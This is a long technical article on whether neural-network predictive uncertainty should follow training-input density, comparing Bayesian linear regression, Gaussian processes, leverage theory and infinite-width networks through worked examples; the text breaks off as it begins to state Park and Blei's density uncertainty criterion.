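# Should a neural network's uncertainty track the density of its training inputs?

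## Predictive uncertainty and how neural networks estimate it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the function's outputs fit a set of examples, each pairing an input $x$ with an outcome $y$. Predictive uncertainty is the doubt about the network's prediction at a new input. For numerical outcomes, the usual measure is the predictive variance, the spread of the model's prediction at one input. Networks often predict well on inputs that resemble their training examples but badly on unfamiliar ones, without a matching rise in reported uncertainty. One proposed remedy ties the uncertainty to the input density $p(x)$, the probability density from which the training inputs were drawn. Park and Blei (2024), in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, require the model's variance at every input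 to be proportional to a fitted measure of how improbable that input is.

They illustrate the difficulty with a one-dimensional example. The training inputs are drawn uniformly from $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$, so none fall between $-2$ and $2$, and each outcome is $x^3$ plus random noise. The examples determine the curve closely within each interval, but not between them. The true cubic fits the data, but so does a curve that climbs to 10 near the origin and comes back down to meet the data at $x=2$.

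How uncertain a model should be where it has no training data depends on what is known about the curve beforehand. Suppose there are no data near $x=0$. Without other knowledge, it is natural to be much more uncertain there than at $x=3$. But a statistician who knew that the outcome was some multiple of $x^3$ would be certain of the curve's value at 0, because every multiple of $x^3$ is zero there.

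### Noise in the outcome and doubt about the model

Part of the predictive variance is aleatoric: it comes from noise in the outcome itself, and more data would not remove it. The rest is epistemic, which is to say that it comes from doubt about the right function. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, wrote the standard introduction to the distinction. For variances, the law of total variance makes the split exact. Write $\theta$ for the parameters and $D$ for the training data, and suppose that several settings of $\theta$ remain plausible after training. Then

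$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x,D]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The aleatoric term is the noise variance, averaged over the plausible settings. The epistemic term is the variance of the mean prediction across those settings. Depeweg and colleagues formalised this use of the identity in 2018, according to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026).

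Suppose three equally plausible networks, A, B and C, are fitted to the two intervals, and the noise has variance 1 everywhere.

| Input | A | B | C | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x=3$ | 26.8 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 1 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| $x=0$ | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

At input 3 the networks nearly agree, and almost all the variance is noise. At input 0 their predictions have mean 0 and average squared deviation $(9+0+9)/3=6$. The noise is the same at both inputs, so the difference in predictive variance is entirely epistemic. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) makes this point about its own experiments, which also assume constant noise. Even when noise varies, it need not vary with density, because a rare input can have an almost noiseless outcome. The claim that variance tracks density is therefore mainly about the epistemic term.

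The split describes uncertainty only through variances, a limitation that *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out. If half the plausible functions pass through $-3$ at the origin and half through $3$, the epistemic variance there is 9. A normal distribution of predictions centred on 0 can have the same variance, even though no plausible function in the first case passes near 0 there. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as noise under one choice of input features and as ignorance under another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for the quantities researchers have tried to fit into them.

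Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would reduce, but Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, objects that this depends on where the data come from. In Young's construction the input is either 0 or 1, and every training example sits at 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at 0. More training examples from the same distribution never reduce the uncertainty about the label at 1, but one observation there removes it. The two-interval problem is a milder case. Another thousand examples from $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$ may barely improve a flexible model's prediction at 0, in the empty interval, while one measurement there would improve it a great deal. So "more data" has to include data at inputs the training distribution never produces.

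### The Bayesian account of a network

Bayesian inference gives the phrase "plausible settings of $\theta$" an exact meaning. It begins with a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution over the parameters before any data. Independent Gaussians centred on zero remain the most common choice, as Sharma, Rainforth and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Unlabelled Data into Bayesian Neural Networks*, note. The likelihood $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ is the probability of an outcome at a given input if $\theta$ were correct. In regression it is usually a Gaussian centred on the network's output $f_\theta(x)$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters once the data are in:

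$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

A prediction at a new input $x_*$ averages over the posterior instead of relying on one best setting. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

Its variance is the predictive variance, and the variance of $f_\theta(x_*)$ under the posterior is the epistemic part.

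Each draw of $\theta$ from the prior gives one curve, so a prior over weights is also a prior over curves. Multiplying by the likelihood leaves substantial probability only on curves that pass close to the training points. These curves must nearly coincide at input 3, but at input 0 they differ as much as the prior allows for curves that fit both clusters.

### Why the input density drops out

Nothing in the two formulas refers to $p(x)$. Seeger, in *Input-dependent Regularization of Conditional Density Models*, proved that this is no accident of notation. Suppose the inputs come from a distribution with its own unknown parameters $\mu$, and suppose the prior treats $\theta$ and $\mu$ as independent. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the labelled inputs and their outcomes, and let $U$ be any further inputs without outcomes. The likelihood of everything observed factors into two pieces,

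$$p(X,Y,U\mid\theta,\mu)=p(Y\mid X,\theta)\;p(X,U\mid\mu),$$

and only one of them contains $\theta$. The other is a constant as far as $\theta$ is concerned, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised:

$$p(\theta\mid X,Y,U)\propto p(Y\mid X,\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Neither a million unlabelled inputs around the origin nor complete knowledge of the input density would change the variance there. Seeger (2009) states the point about density explicitly in *A Taxonomy for Semi-Supervised Learning Methods*, and Sharma and colleagues give the same result for unlabelled data in conventional Bayesian neural networks. The locations of the *labelled* inputs do matter, because each $x_i$ appears in the likelihood with its $y_i$. The density can therefore influence the posterior only by determining where labelled points tend to fall.

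The density also affects uncertainty indirectly through ordinary training. The loss is an average over training inputs, so mistakes in regions where $p(x)$ is close to zero add almost nothing to it. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, infer that training controls a network's uncertainty only on inputs similar to the training inputs, unless unusual ones are deliberately included. They also doubt that a Bayesian treatment alone fixes this. In their thought experiment, a model class contains just two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data have identified the right one, the epistemic variance is zero everywhere, including regions with no data.

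The model's behavior in the gap then depends heavily on the prior over functions. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, show this in a synthetic regression experiment with separated clusters of training points. They added a fixed random function to a trainable network and repeated this for ten random functions. Training cancelled the random function at the data, and whatever remained elsewhere served as the uncertainty. When the fixed functions were random networks of a standard kind, the uncertainty collapsed between the clusters. These functions were nearly straight lines across the whole range, so cancelling them at the data largely cancelled them in between too. With wavier random functions, built from cosines, the uncertainty remained and grew with distance from the data.

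Bayesian inference can take the input density into account if we drop the assumption that $\theta$ and $\mu$ are independent. Seeger proposed a prior $p(\theta\mid\mu)$, under which unlabelled inputs can change beliefs about the function. He asked whether it makes sense to penalise a model for roughness in regions where inputs almost never fall. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead places a prior on the data-generating distribution, and uncertainty about the network follows from uncertainty about that distribution. Even then, the variance in regions without data depends on a base distribution that the modeller chooses in advance.

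### How the posterior is approximated

Computing the exact posterior is infeasible for all but the simplest networks. Six methods recur in the literature on density and uncertainty, and they differ a good deal in how much computation they need and how closely they approximate the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg survey all six.

*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws samples of $\theta$ by simulating a particle that moves over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. If the run is long enough, the samples follow the true posterior. HMC takes so much computation that researchers mostly use it on small problems, as a reference for judging methods that need less.

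*Variational inference* replaces the posterior by the closest member $q(\theta)$ of a simpler family. In the *mean-field* version all the weights are independent, usually with a separate Gaussian for each. Fitting $q$ means maximising the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

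The sum measures fit to the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Maximising the difference is equivalent to minimising the divergence from $q$ to the true posterior. Predictions average over samples from $q$. Treating the weights as independent keeps the computation manageable, but it limits how well $q$ can represent uncertainty between clusters of data. For a curve to stay fixed at the data and vary in between, changes in one weight must offset changes in another, and independent weights cannot capture this. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that mean-field error bars failed to widen between two clusters where HMC's did, with the same network and prior.

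Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random subset of hidden units at each step. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed *Monte Carlo dropout*, which also does this at prediction time. Repeated passes through the network then give different outputs, and their variance estimates the model's uncertainty. The procedure amounts to variational inference with a rather narrow family of approximating distributions. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that this method, too, underestimates uncertainty between clusters of training inputs.

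A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, commonly five, that start from different random weights and train separately. Each network predicts a mean and a noise variance. The average of the noise variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means estimates the epistemic part, as in the table above. Ensembles have done better than most approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks, but the basic method has no explicit prior, and each added network requires more computation.

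The *Laplace approximation* fits a Gaussian to the posterior around a peak $\theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}$ found by ordinary training. Its covariance $\Sigma$ is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at the peak, so the variance is large in directions where the data barely constrain the weights. The *linearised* version also treats the network as linear in its weights near the peak. The predictive variance is then $\sigma^2+g(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Inverting the full curvature matrix takes too much computation for large networks, so many users apply the method only to the last layer.

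A *Gaussian process* puts the prior directly on functions instead of on weights. The function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two inputs, which measures how strongly they vary together. With Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula, although the computation required rises steeply with the number of examples. Under suitable priors, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, so the formula can also show what exact inference would do in very wide networks.

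### Scores for comparing the estimates

*Accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the most probable class is the correct one. It takes no account of confidence.

*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the test examples, so lower is better. A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11 on that example, and one that gives it 0.01 scores 4.6. In regression, the score depends on the stated variance. If an outcome lands 3 units from the predicted mean, a Gaussian prediction with variance 1 scores 5.4, and one with variance 7 (the total at $x=0$ in the table) scores 2.5.

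*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If a bin's average confidence is 0.9 and 80% of its predictions are correct, its gap is 0.1. The result depends on the choice of bins. Uninformative predictions can also have a low ECE, since a classifier that always reports the overall class frequencies can score close to zero.

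*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well an uncertainty score separates ordinary inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which the training distribution would rarely or never produce. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so multiplying every variance by a hundred would leave it unchanged.

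Researchers normally compute accuracy, NLL and ECE on held-out inputs that resemble the training inputs. Park and Blei, for instance, compute all three on test images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the datasets they also train on, and use photographs of house numbers as OOD inputs for AUROC. Good scores on familiar inputs are weak evidence that a method's uncertainty is reliable in a gap between training inputs. Foong and colleagues tested methods in such a gap by sorting the examples in standard regression datasets by one input variable, training on the outer thirds and testing on the middle third. Mean-field variational inference, which had been among the best methods on the usual random splits, failed catastrophically on two of the datasets.

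## How exact Bayesian variance depends on the training inputs

The input density cancels out of Bayes' rule, but the posterior still depends on the locations of the labelled inputs. A few models have an exact formula for the resulting variance. Park and Blei take their principle from the simplest of these models, Bayesian linear regression.

### Linear regression

The model's prediction is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of the components of the input. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha$, and the noise in the outcome has variance $1/\beta$. Let the $N$ training inputs be the rows of a matrix $X$. The log posterior is then, up to a constant,

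$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2+\alpha\, w^\top w\Big].$$

This is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian. Its covariance is the inverse of the matrix that multiplies the quadratic terms, $\Lambda=\beta X^\top X+\alpha I$. The outcomes $y_i$ appear only in the linear terms. They move the posterior mean but have no effect on the covariance, so anyone who knows the inputs and the noise level can compute the variance before measuring a single outcome. At a new input $x$ it is

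$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x,D]=\frac{1}{\beta}+x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x ,$$

where the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic.

Park and Blei rewrite the second term by dividing $\Lambda$ by $\beta N$. With

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\Big(X^\top X+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}I\Big),\qquad E(x)=\tfrac12\,x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x,$$

the predictive variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}[y\mid x,D]=\frac{1}{\beta}+\frac{2}{\beta N}E(x).$$

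The function $E$ is an energy, meaning that it equals a negative log density up to an additive constant, in this case the density of a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Apart from the small contribution of the prior, $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the training inputs, so the Gaussian is fitted to those inputs. Park and Blei conclude that linear regression derives its uncertainty from a density model of the inputs, with high variance for improbable inputs and low variance for probable ones.

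The algebra is right, but the Gaussian peaks at the origin wherever the data lie. If every training input were close to 100, the energy and the epistemic variance at 0 would still be zero. The variance is zero there regardless of the density of the inputs, because the model has no intercept and so every function in it passes through the origin, just as every multiple of $x^3$ does.

An intercept removes the origin's special role. For one-dimensional inputs with mean $\bar x$ and variance $s^2$, noise variance $\sigma^2=1/\beta$ and a flat prior (the limit $\alpha\to0$), the epistemic variance is

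$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{s^2}\right).$$

The fraction in the brackets is twice the energy of a Gaussian with the inputs' own mean and variance. Park and Blei's interpretation therefore still holds after the change, but with a better-fitting Gaussian and an added constant.

### A straight line through two clusters

Put 10 training inputs at $-3$ and 10 at $3$, with noise variance 1. Then $N=20$, $\bar x=0$ and $s^2=9$, and the epistemic variance is

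$$\frac{1}{20}+\frac{x^2}{180}.$$

That is 0.10 at input 3, where half the data lie, and 0.25 at input 6. It is lowest at input 0, in the middle of the gap in the data, where it is 0.05.

The variance changes with the input because the fitted line's height combines the outcomes differently at each point. At 3, the line passes through the average of the ten outcomes measured there, which has variance $1/10$. At 0, it passes midway between the two cluster averages, so its height there is the average of all 20 outcomes and has variance $1/20$. At 6, its height is one and a half times the right-hand average minus half the left-hand one, with variance $(2.25+0.25)/10=0.25$. If the true function is a line, these variances are correct, and the data determine the function best in the gap.

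The Gaussian fitted to these inputs has mean 0 and variance 9, so its density is highest at 0, where there are no data. The Bayesian variance follows this fitted density exactly, rather than the real distribution of the inputs. Any 20 inputs with the same mean and variance give the same curve. With 18 inputs at 0 and one each at $-9.49$ and $9.49$, for example, the Bayesian variance at 3 would still be 0.10.

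Adding data at the two clusters also lowers the variance everywhere. With a thousand times as many inputs at each cluster, the variance at 6 falls from 0.25 to 0.00025, although the density there is as low as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that, in models with a distribution over a fixed set of parameters, the approximate posterior contracted as the training set grew, and its uncertainty became worse at picking out OOD inputs. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) points out a similar limitation of linear classifiers, which cannot have high epistemic uncertainty far from their decision boundary, even when the input is distant from the training data.

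One extra feature reverses the pattern. Let the model be $a+bx+cx^2$, with flat priors on $a$ and $b$ and a prior variance of $\tau^2$ on the curvature coefficient $c$. The function can be rewritten as

$$f(x)=(a+9c)+bx+c\,(x^2-9).$$

The last term vanishes at both clusters, so the data contain no information about $c$. The epistemic variance is therefore the straight-line value plus $\tau^2(x^2-9)^2$. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1 for $c$, the variance at 0 rises from 0.05 to 0.86, while the variance at 3 remains 0.10. Both calculations use the same inputs, so the difference comes entirely from which curves the prior allows.

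### Gaussian processes and the kernel-density analogy

A Gaussian process can allow a much richer set of curves. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs and $k_x$ the vector of kernel values between $x$ and each of them. The epistemic variance at $x$ is

$$k(x,x)-k_x^\top(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x .$$

The first term is the prior variance. The second is the reduction due to the data, and again it does not involve the outcomes.

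A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2\ell^2)$. Its length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before their function values become nearly independent. Applied to the two clusters, again with noise variance 1, the formula gives these epistemic variances:

| Model | At 0 (gap) | At 3 (data) | At 6 (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, flat prior | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
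| RBF kernel, $\ell=1$ | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| RBF kernel, $\ell=3$ | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| RBF kernel, $\ell=10$ | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

With a short length scale, the variance returns to its prior value of 1 wherever there are no data. With $\ell=10$, curves drawn from the prior typically barely bend over six units, and the variance is again lower in the gap than in the clusters.

D'Angelo and Henning explain the short-length-scale behavior by comparing the formula with a kernel density estimate. This is a way of estimating $p(x)$ that places a small bump on every training input and averages the bumps. The Gaussian-process variance can be written as

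$$k(x,x)-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x)\,k(x,x_i),$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ is the $i$-th entry of $(K+\sigma^2I)^{-1}k_x$. For the RBF kernel the first term is constant, and the second is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training inputs. D'Angelo and Henning therefore describe the variance, loosely, as a constant minus $p(x)$.

The weights $\beta_i(x)$ can be negative, contrary to what D'Angelo and Henning state, and this makes the analogy looser. Each $\beta_i(x)$ is also the weight of outcome $y_i$ in the mean prediction, and extrapolation needs negative weights, as in the straight-line prediction at 6. With $\ell=10$, a prediction at 6 gives each outcome at $-3$ a weight of about $-0.013$.

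"Constant minus density" also fails where data are plentiful, because data can't reduce the variance by more than the prior variance. If $n$ inputs lie at one point, and the prior and noise variances are both 1, the variance there is $1/(1+n)$. Going from 10 inputs to 100 raises the reduction only from 0.91 to 0.99, but the variance falls by a factor of about nine. So where data are plentiful, the variance behaves more like the reciprocal of the density than like a constant minus the density.

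Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019), in *Posterior Variance Analysis of Gaussian Processes with Application to Average Learning Curves*, prove a bound that needs no analogy. Suppose the kernel depends only on distance and decreases with it. If $m$ training inputs lie within distance $\rho$ of $x$, the epistemic variance there is at most

$$k(0)-\frac{k(\rho)^2}{k(0)+\sigma^2/m}.$$

Many nearby inputs thus guarantee a low variance, but the variance can also be low without them. With $\ell=10$, the variance at 0 is 0.06 even though the nearest input is three units away. Lederer and colleagues also show that the variance at $x$ shrinks to zero with unlimited data if the density is positive all around $x$. This condition is stronger than necessary, because inputs packed along a line through $x$ are enough, even in the plane, where a line has no area.

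### Leverage and a theorem about density

A precise law for how the variance depends on density is available through leverage, a number saying how weakly the training inputs pin down the fitted function at a point. In linear regression it is $x^\top(X^\top X+\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}I)^{-1}x$, which is the epistemic variance divided by the noise variance. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, extend the idea to kernels by way of a minimisation problem:

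$$C_\lambda(z)=\min_{f:\,f(z)=1}\;\int f(x)^2\,p(x)\,dx+\lambda\|f\|^2 .$$

The kernel defines the norm $\|f\|$, which is large for rough functions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty, or regularisation. The minimum $C_\lambda(z)$ is called the regularised Christoffel function, after a similar quantity in the theory of polynomials. The leverage at $z$ is $1/C_\lambda(z)$.

The minimisation is over functions that equal 1 at $z$, and the minimum is low if one of them has a small norm and is close to zero at probable inputs. Adding a multiple of such a function to the fitted function would change the value at $z$ and hardly disturb the fit, so the data determine that value poorly. In a sparse region, a broad, smooth bump around $z$ meets these conditions. In a dense region, such a bump overlaps many probable inputs, and a spike narrow enough to avoid them has a large norm, so the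 minimum is higher and the leverage lower.

To connect this with Gaussian processes, replace the integral by an average over the $n$ training inputs and set $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$. A standard matrix identity then gives

$$\text{epistemic variance at }z=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{C_\lambda(z)} .$$

The theorem describes $C_\lambda$ for a known density as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Its clearest case is a Sobolev kernel of smoothness $s$, whose norm penalises squared derivatives up to order $s$. In $d$ dimensions, with $s>d/2$, Pauwels and colleagues prove that

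$$\frac{1}{C_\lambda(z)}\sim q_0\,\lambda^{-d/(2s)}\,p(z)^{\,d/(2s)-1},$$

where $q_0$ depends only on the kernel. The result holds at points where the density is positive and continuous. The kernel must depend only on the difference between two inputs, and its Fourier transform must be positive and fall off like a power of frequency, with a further condition that rules out product kernels. Multiplying by $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$ turns the leverage into a variance:

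$$\text{epistemic variance at }z\approx q_0\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,p(z)}\right)^{1-d/(2s)} .$$

The density enters only through $n\,p(z)$, the expected number of training inputs per unit of volume. How much it matters depends on the dimension and the smoothness:

| Dimension $d$ | Smoothness $s$ | Power of $1/p$ | Variance when density falls to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | × 2 |
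| 1 | 2 | 3/4 | × 2.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | × 1.4 |
| 10 | 6 | 1/6 | × 1.3 |

Under a smoother prior, more distant training points help determine the function's value at a given input. This lowers the variance everywhere but makes it more sensitive to density. When $s$ barely exceeds $d/2$, the variance hardly depends on density.

In practice, a Gaussian process is fitted to a finite sample, and the penalty $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$ shrinks quickly as data arrive. Pauwels and colleagues show that a random sample can stand in for the density if $\lambda^2\sqrt n$ is large, but this choice of $\lambda$ violates that condition. Chen and Yang (2021) give sharper error bounds in *Fast Statistical Leverage Score Approximation in Kernel Ridge Regression*. In one dimension, $\lambda=\sigma^2/n$ meets their conditions for randomly drawn inputs if $s$ exceeds 2, and for inputs spaced regularly according to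 the density even if $s=1$.

Chen and Yang approximate the leverage at an input by an integral that contains only the local density and the kernel's Fourier transform. For the exponential kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|/\ell)$ in one dimension, which has $s=1$, the integral can be solved by hand, and the epistemic variance comes out as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2\ell\,n\,p(x)/\sigma^2}} .$$

With $\ell=\sigma^2=1$, a drop from 100 inputs per unit length to 25 doubles the variance, from 0.07 to 0.14, as the theorem predicts. A drop from 1 input per unit length to 0.25 raises the variance only from 0.58 to 0.82, because it is approaching the prior variance. Chen and Yang's rule of thumb for leverage is also a power law in the density, with a ceiling where the density is very low.

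They compared their approximation with exact leverage scores on three public datasets of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 points. On the least favourable dataset, the ratio of approximate to exact scores had 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.77 and 1.26. Giving every point the same score widened that range to 0.53 and 1.63. Local density therefore predicts leverage fairly well at the training points. In their one-dimensional simulations, the absolute errors were largest where density was low, such as in the smaller of two clusters.

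Outside the support of the distribution, where a whole neighbourhood of $z$ has zero density, the power law no longer applies. Pauwels and colleagues show that for these kernels $C_\lambda(z)$ is then at most a constant times $\lambda$, so the leverage grows at least as fast as $1/\lambda$. The variance is $\lambda$ times the leverage, so it stays above some positive value as $\lambda$ shrinks. The density is zero throughout such a region, so it cannot explain why the variance differs between points. For example, if the training inputs are spread over $[-4,-2]$ and $[2,4]$ and the kernel is the exponential kernel with $\ell=1$, unlimited data make the function's values on both intervals certain. Between the intervals, the variance is 0.96 at 0, 0.86 at 1 and 0.18 at 1.9, and these differences are due to the kernel and the distances to the two edges.

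The theorem probably does not extend to the RBF kernel, the one behind the kernel-density analogy. Pauwels and colleagues conjecture that it fails there because the minimising function no longer concentrates around $z$ quickly enough. In their simulations, the density jumped between constant levels. Each jump affected the Christoffel function only nearby with Matérn kernels, which include the exponential kernel, but the effect spread well beyond the jump with the RBF kernel, so the variance at a point also depends on the density elsewhere.

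### Local averages

An older and simpler estimator gives a reciprocal law. To estimate a function at $x$, average the outcomes of all training inputs within a window of width $h$. The window contains about $n\,h\,p(x)$ of them, and the average of $m$ independent outcomes has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Silverman (1984), in *Spline Smoothing*, gives the general version, in which inputs near the centre of the window may count for more:

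$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,h\,p(x)}\int K(u)^2\,du ,$$

where $K$ is the weighting function. At a quarter of the density, the variance is four times as large.

The law changes if the window adapts to the data. An average over the $k$ nearest neighbours has variance $\sigma^2/k$ at any density, because the window widens until it holds $k$ inputs. *Nearest neighbor empirical processes* (2021) compares this average with the fixed-width one and notes that sparse regions badly degrade the fixed-width average.

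Silverman showed that cubic smoothing splines lie between the two. A cubic spline minimises squared error plus a penalty on the squared second derivative, and in large samples it behaves like a local average whose window width is proportional to $p(x)^{-1/4}$. Substituting that width into the variance formula gives variance proportional to $p(x)^{-3/4}$. The theorem of Pauwels and colleagues gives the same exponent for $d=1$ and $s=2$, where the norm penalises second derivatives.

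These formulas for averages measure only the noise in the outcomes. In the two-cluster example, a ten-neighbour average at input 6 uses the ten outcomes measured at 3, so its variance is 0.10, the same as at 3. A Bayesian posterior variance also includes uncertainty about how the function changes between 3 and 6.

### Infinitely wide networks

The same formula holds exactly for Bayesian neural networks in the limit of infinite width, provided the prior variance of each weight is inversely proportional to the width of its layer. The architecture determines the kernel.

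D'Angelo and Henning used this limit to ask whether the exact posterior variance of common networks reflects the inputs. They focused on the ReLU activation, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) describes the experiments in detail. The main experiment used 20 training inputs drawn from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$. The researchers treated the task as regression with noise variance 0.02, so that the posterior variance had an exact formula.

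With the RBF kernel, the variance was low at the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, it did not mirror the distribution of the inputs, although the network fitted the data well. D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons why the density analogy breaks down. The ReLU kernel did not behave like a function of the distance between two inputs, and its prior variance is not constant. With one hidden layer and all variance parameters equal to 1, the prior variance in $d$ dimensions is

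$$1.5+\frac{\|x\|^2}{2d}.$$

In the plane, the prior variance is 1.5 at the origin and 3.5 at each cluster centre, so it is lowest in the empty region in the middle.

For the one-dimensional clusters at $-3$ and $3$, with ten inputs each and noise variance 1, the same kernel gives an epistemic variance of 0.63 at 0, 0.10 at 3 and 1.29 at 6. The variance is higher in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters. But it is about twice as high at 6 as at 0, even though both points have zero density and are equally far from the nearest training input.

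A second dataset had 50 inputs on two concentric rings, which left the centre and the space between the rings empty. The RBF kernel gave high variance in both empty regions, but the ReLU networks did not.

Other architectures come closer to the RBF pattern. In the infinite-width limit, a network with cosine activations has an RBF kernel plus a constant and a smaller term that links each input to the mirror image of the other. Its variance on the two clusters looked much like that of the RBF kernel. An RBF network, whose hidden units respond to inputs near learned centres, has a kernel that multiplies an RBF factor by terms that decay with distance from the origin. Its variance was high between the clusters but faded towards the edges of the plot, where the prior variance is also low.

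Real networks have finite width, so the researchers also sampled their posteriors with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, running five parallel chains of 5,000 steps on networks of width 5 and 100. At moderate widths the variance already resembled that of the infinite network with the same activation. An RBF network with 500 hidden units also reproduced the high variance in the centre of the rings and between them. Mean-field inference can lose uncertainty in a gap through approximation error alone, but the ReLU pattern appeared both in an exact calculation and in a method that samples the posterior closely, so the prior must account for much of it. D'Angelo and Henning also found that the prior on the weights matters. With two different weight priors, the same network fitted the data well but gave very different variances away from the data.

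These experiments used at most two input dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning also computed exact variances for images of handwritten digits, labelling the digits in each pair $-1$ and $1$ and training on 1,000 images. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, the points of lowest variance were often not recognisable digits, and some ordinary test digits had higher variance than some pictures of clothing. The RBF kernel was among the most accurate but did not detect unfamiliar images better than the other kernels. With a short length scale it gave high variance to test digits, and with a long one it gave low variance to some clothing images. No intermediate length scale avoided both errors, because some clothing images were closer to the training digits, pixel by pixel, than some test digits were.

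### How the laws differ

| Model | Epistemic variance, or variance of the estimate | Effect of unlimited data on both sides of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, flat prior | $\sigma^2/N$ times one plus twice the energy of a fitted Gaussian | Falls to zero in the gap |
| Gaussian process, Sobolev kernel | Proportional to $(\sigma^2/np)^{1-d/(2s)}$ where data are plentiful | Stays positive in the gap |
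| Average over a fixed window | Proportional to $\sigma^2/np$ | No estimate if the window is empty |
| Average of $k$ nearest neighbours | $\sigma^2/k$ | No effect if $k$ is fixed |

Only the first law is linear in an energy. If the energy for the others is $E(x)=-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the true density, a variance proportional to $p(x)^{-a}$ is proportional to $e^{aE(x)}$, so it grows exponentially with energy. Dividing the density by four always adds $\log 4\approx1.39$ to this energy. That would add a fixed amount to the variance under a linear law, but it multiplies the variance by $4^a$ under a power law. This factor is 2 for a Sobolev kernel with $d=1$ and $s=1$, and 4 for a fixed-window average.

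## What it means for uncertainty to track input density

Park and Blei turn the linear-regression law into a requirement for every model, including networks whose exact posterior would follow another law.

### The density uncertainty criterion

Take a model $f(x;\theta)$ whose parameters have a distribution $q(\theta)$ after training, such as a variational posterior. Park and Blei fit a second model to the training inputs alone. Its density is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, where the energy $E(x)$ is never negative. The first model satisfies the *density uncertainty criterion* if

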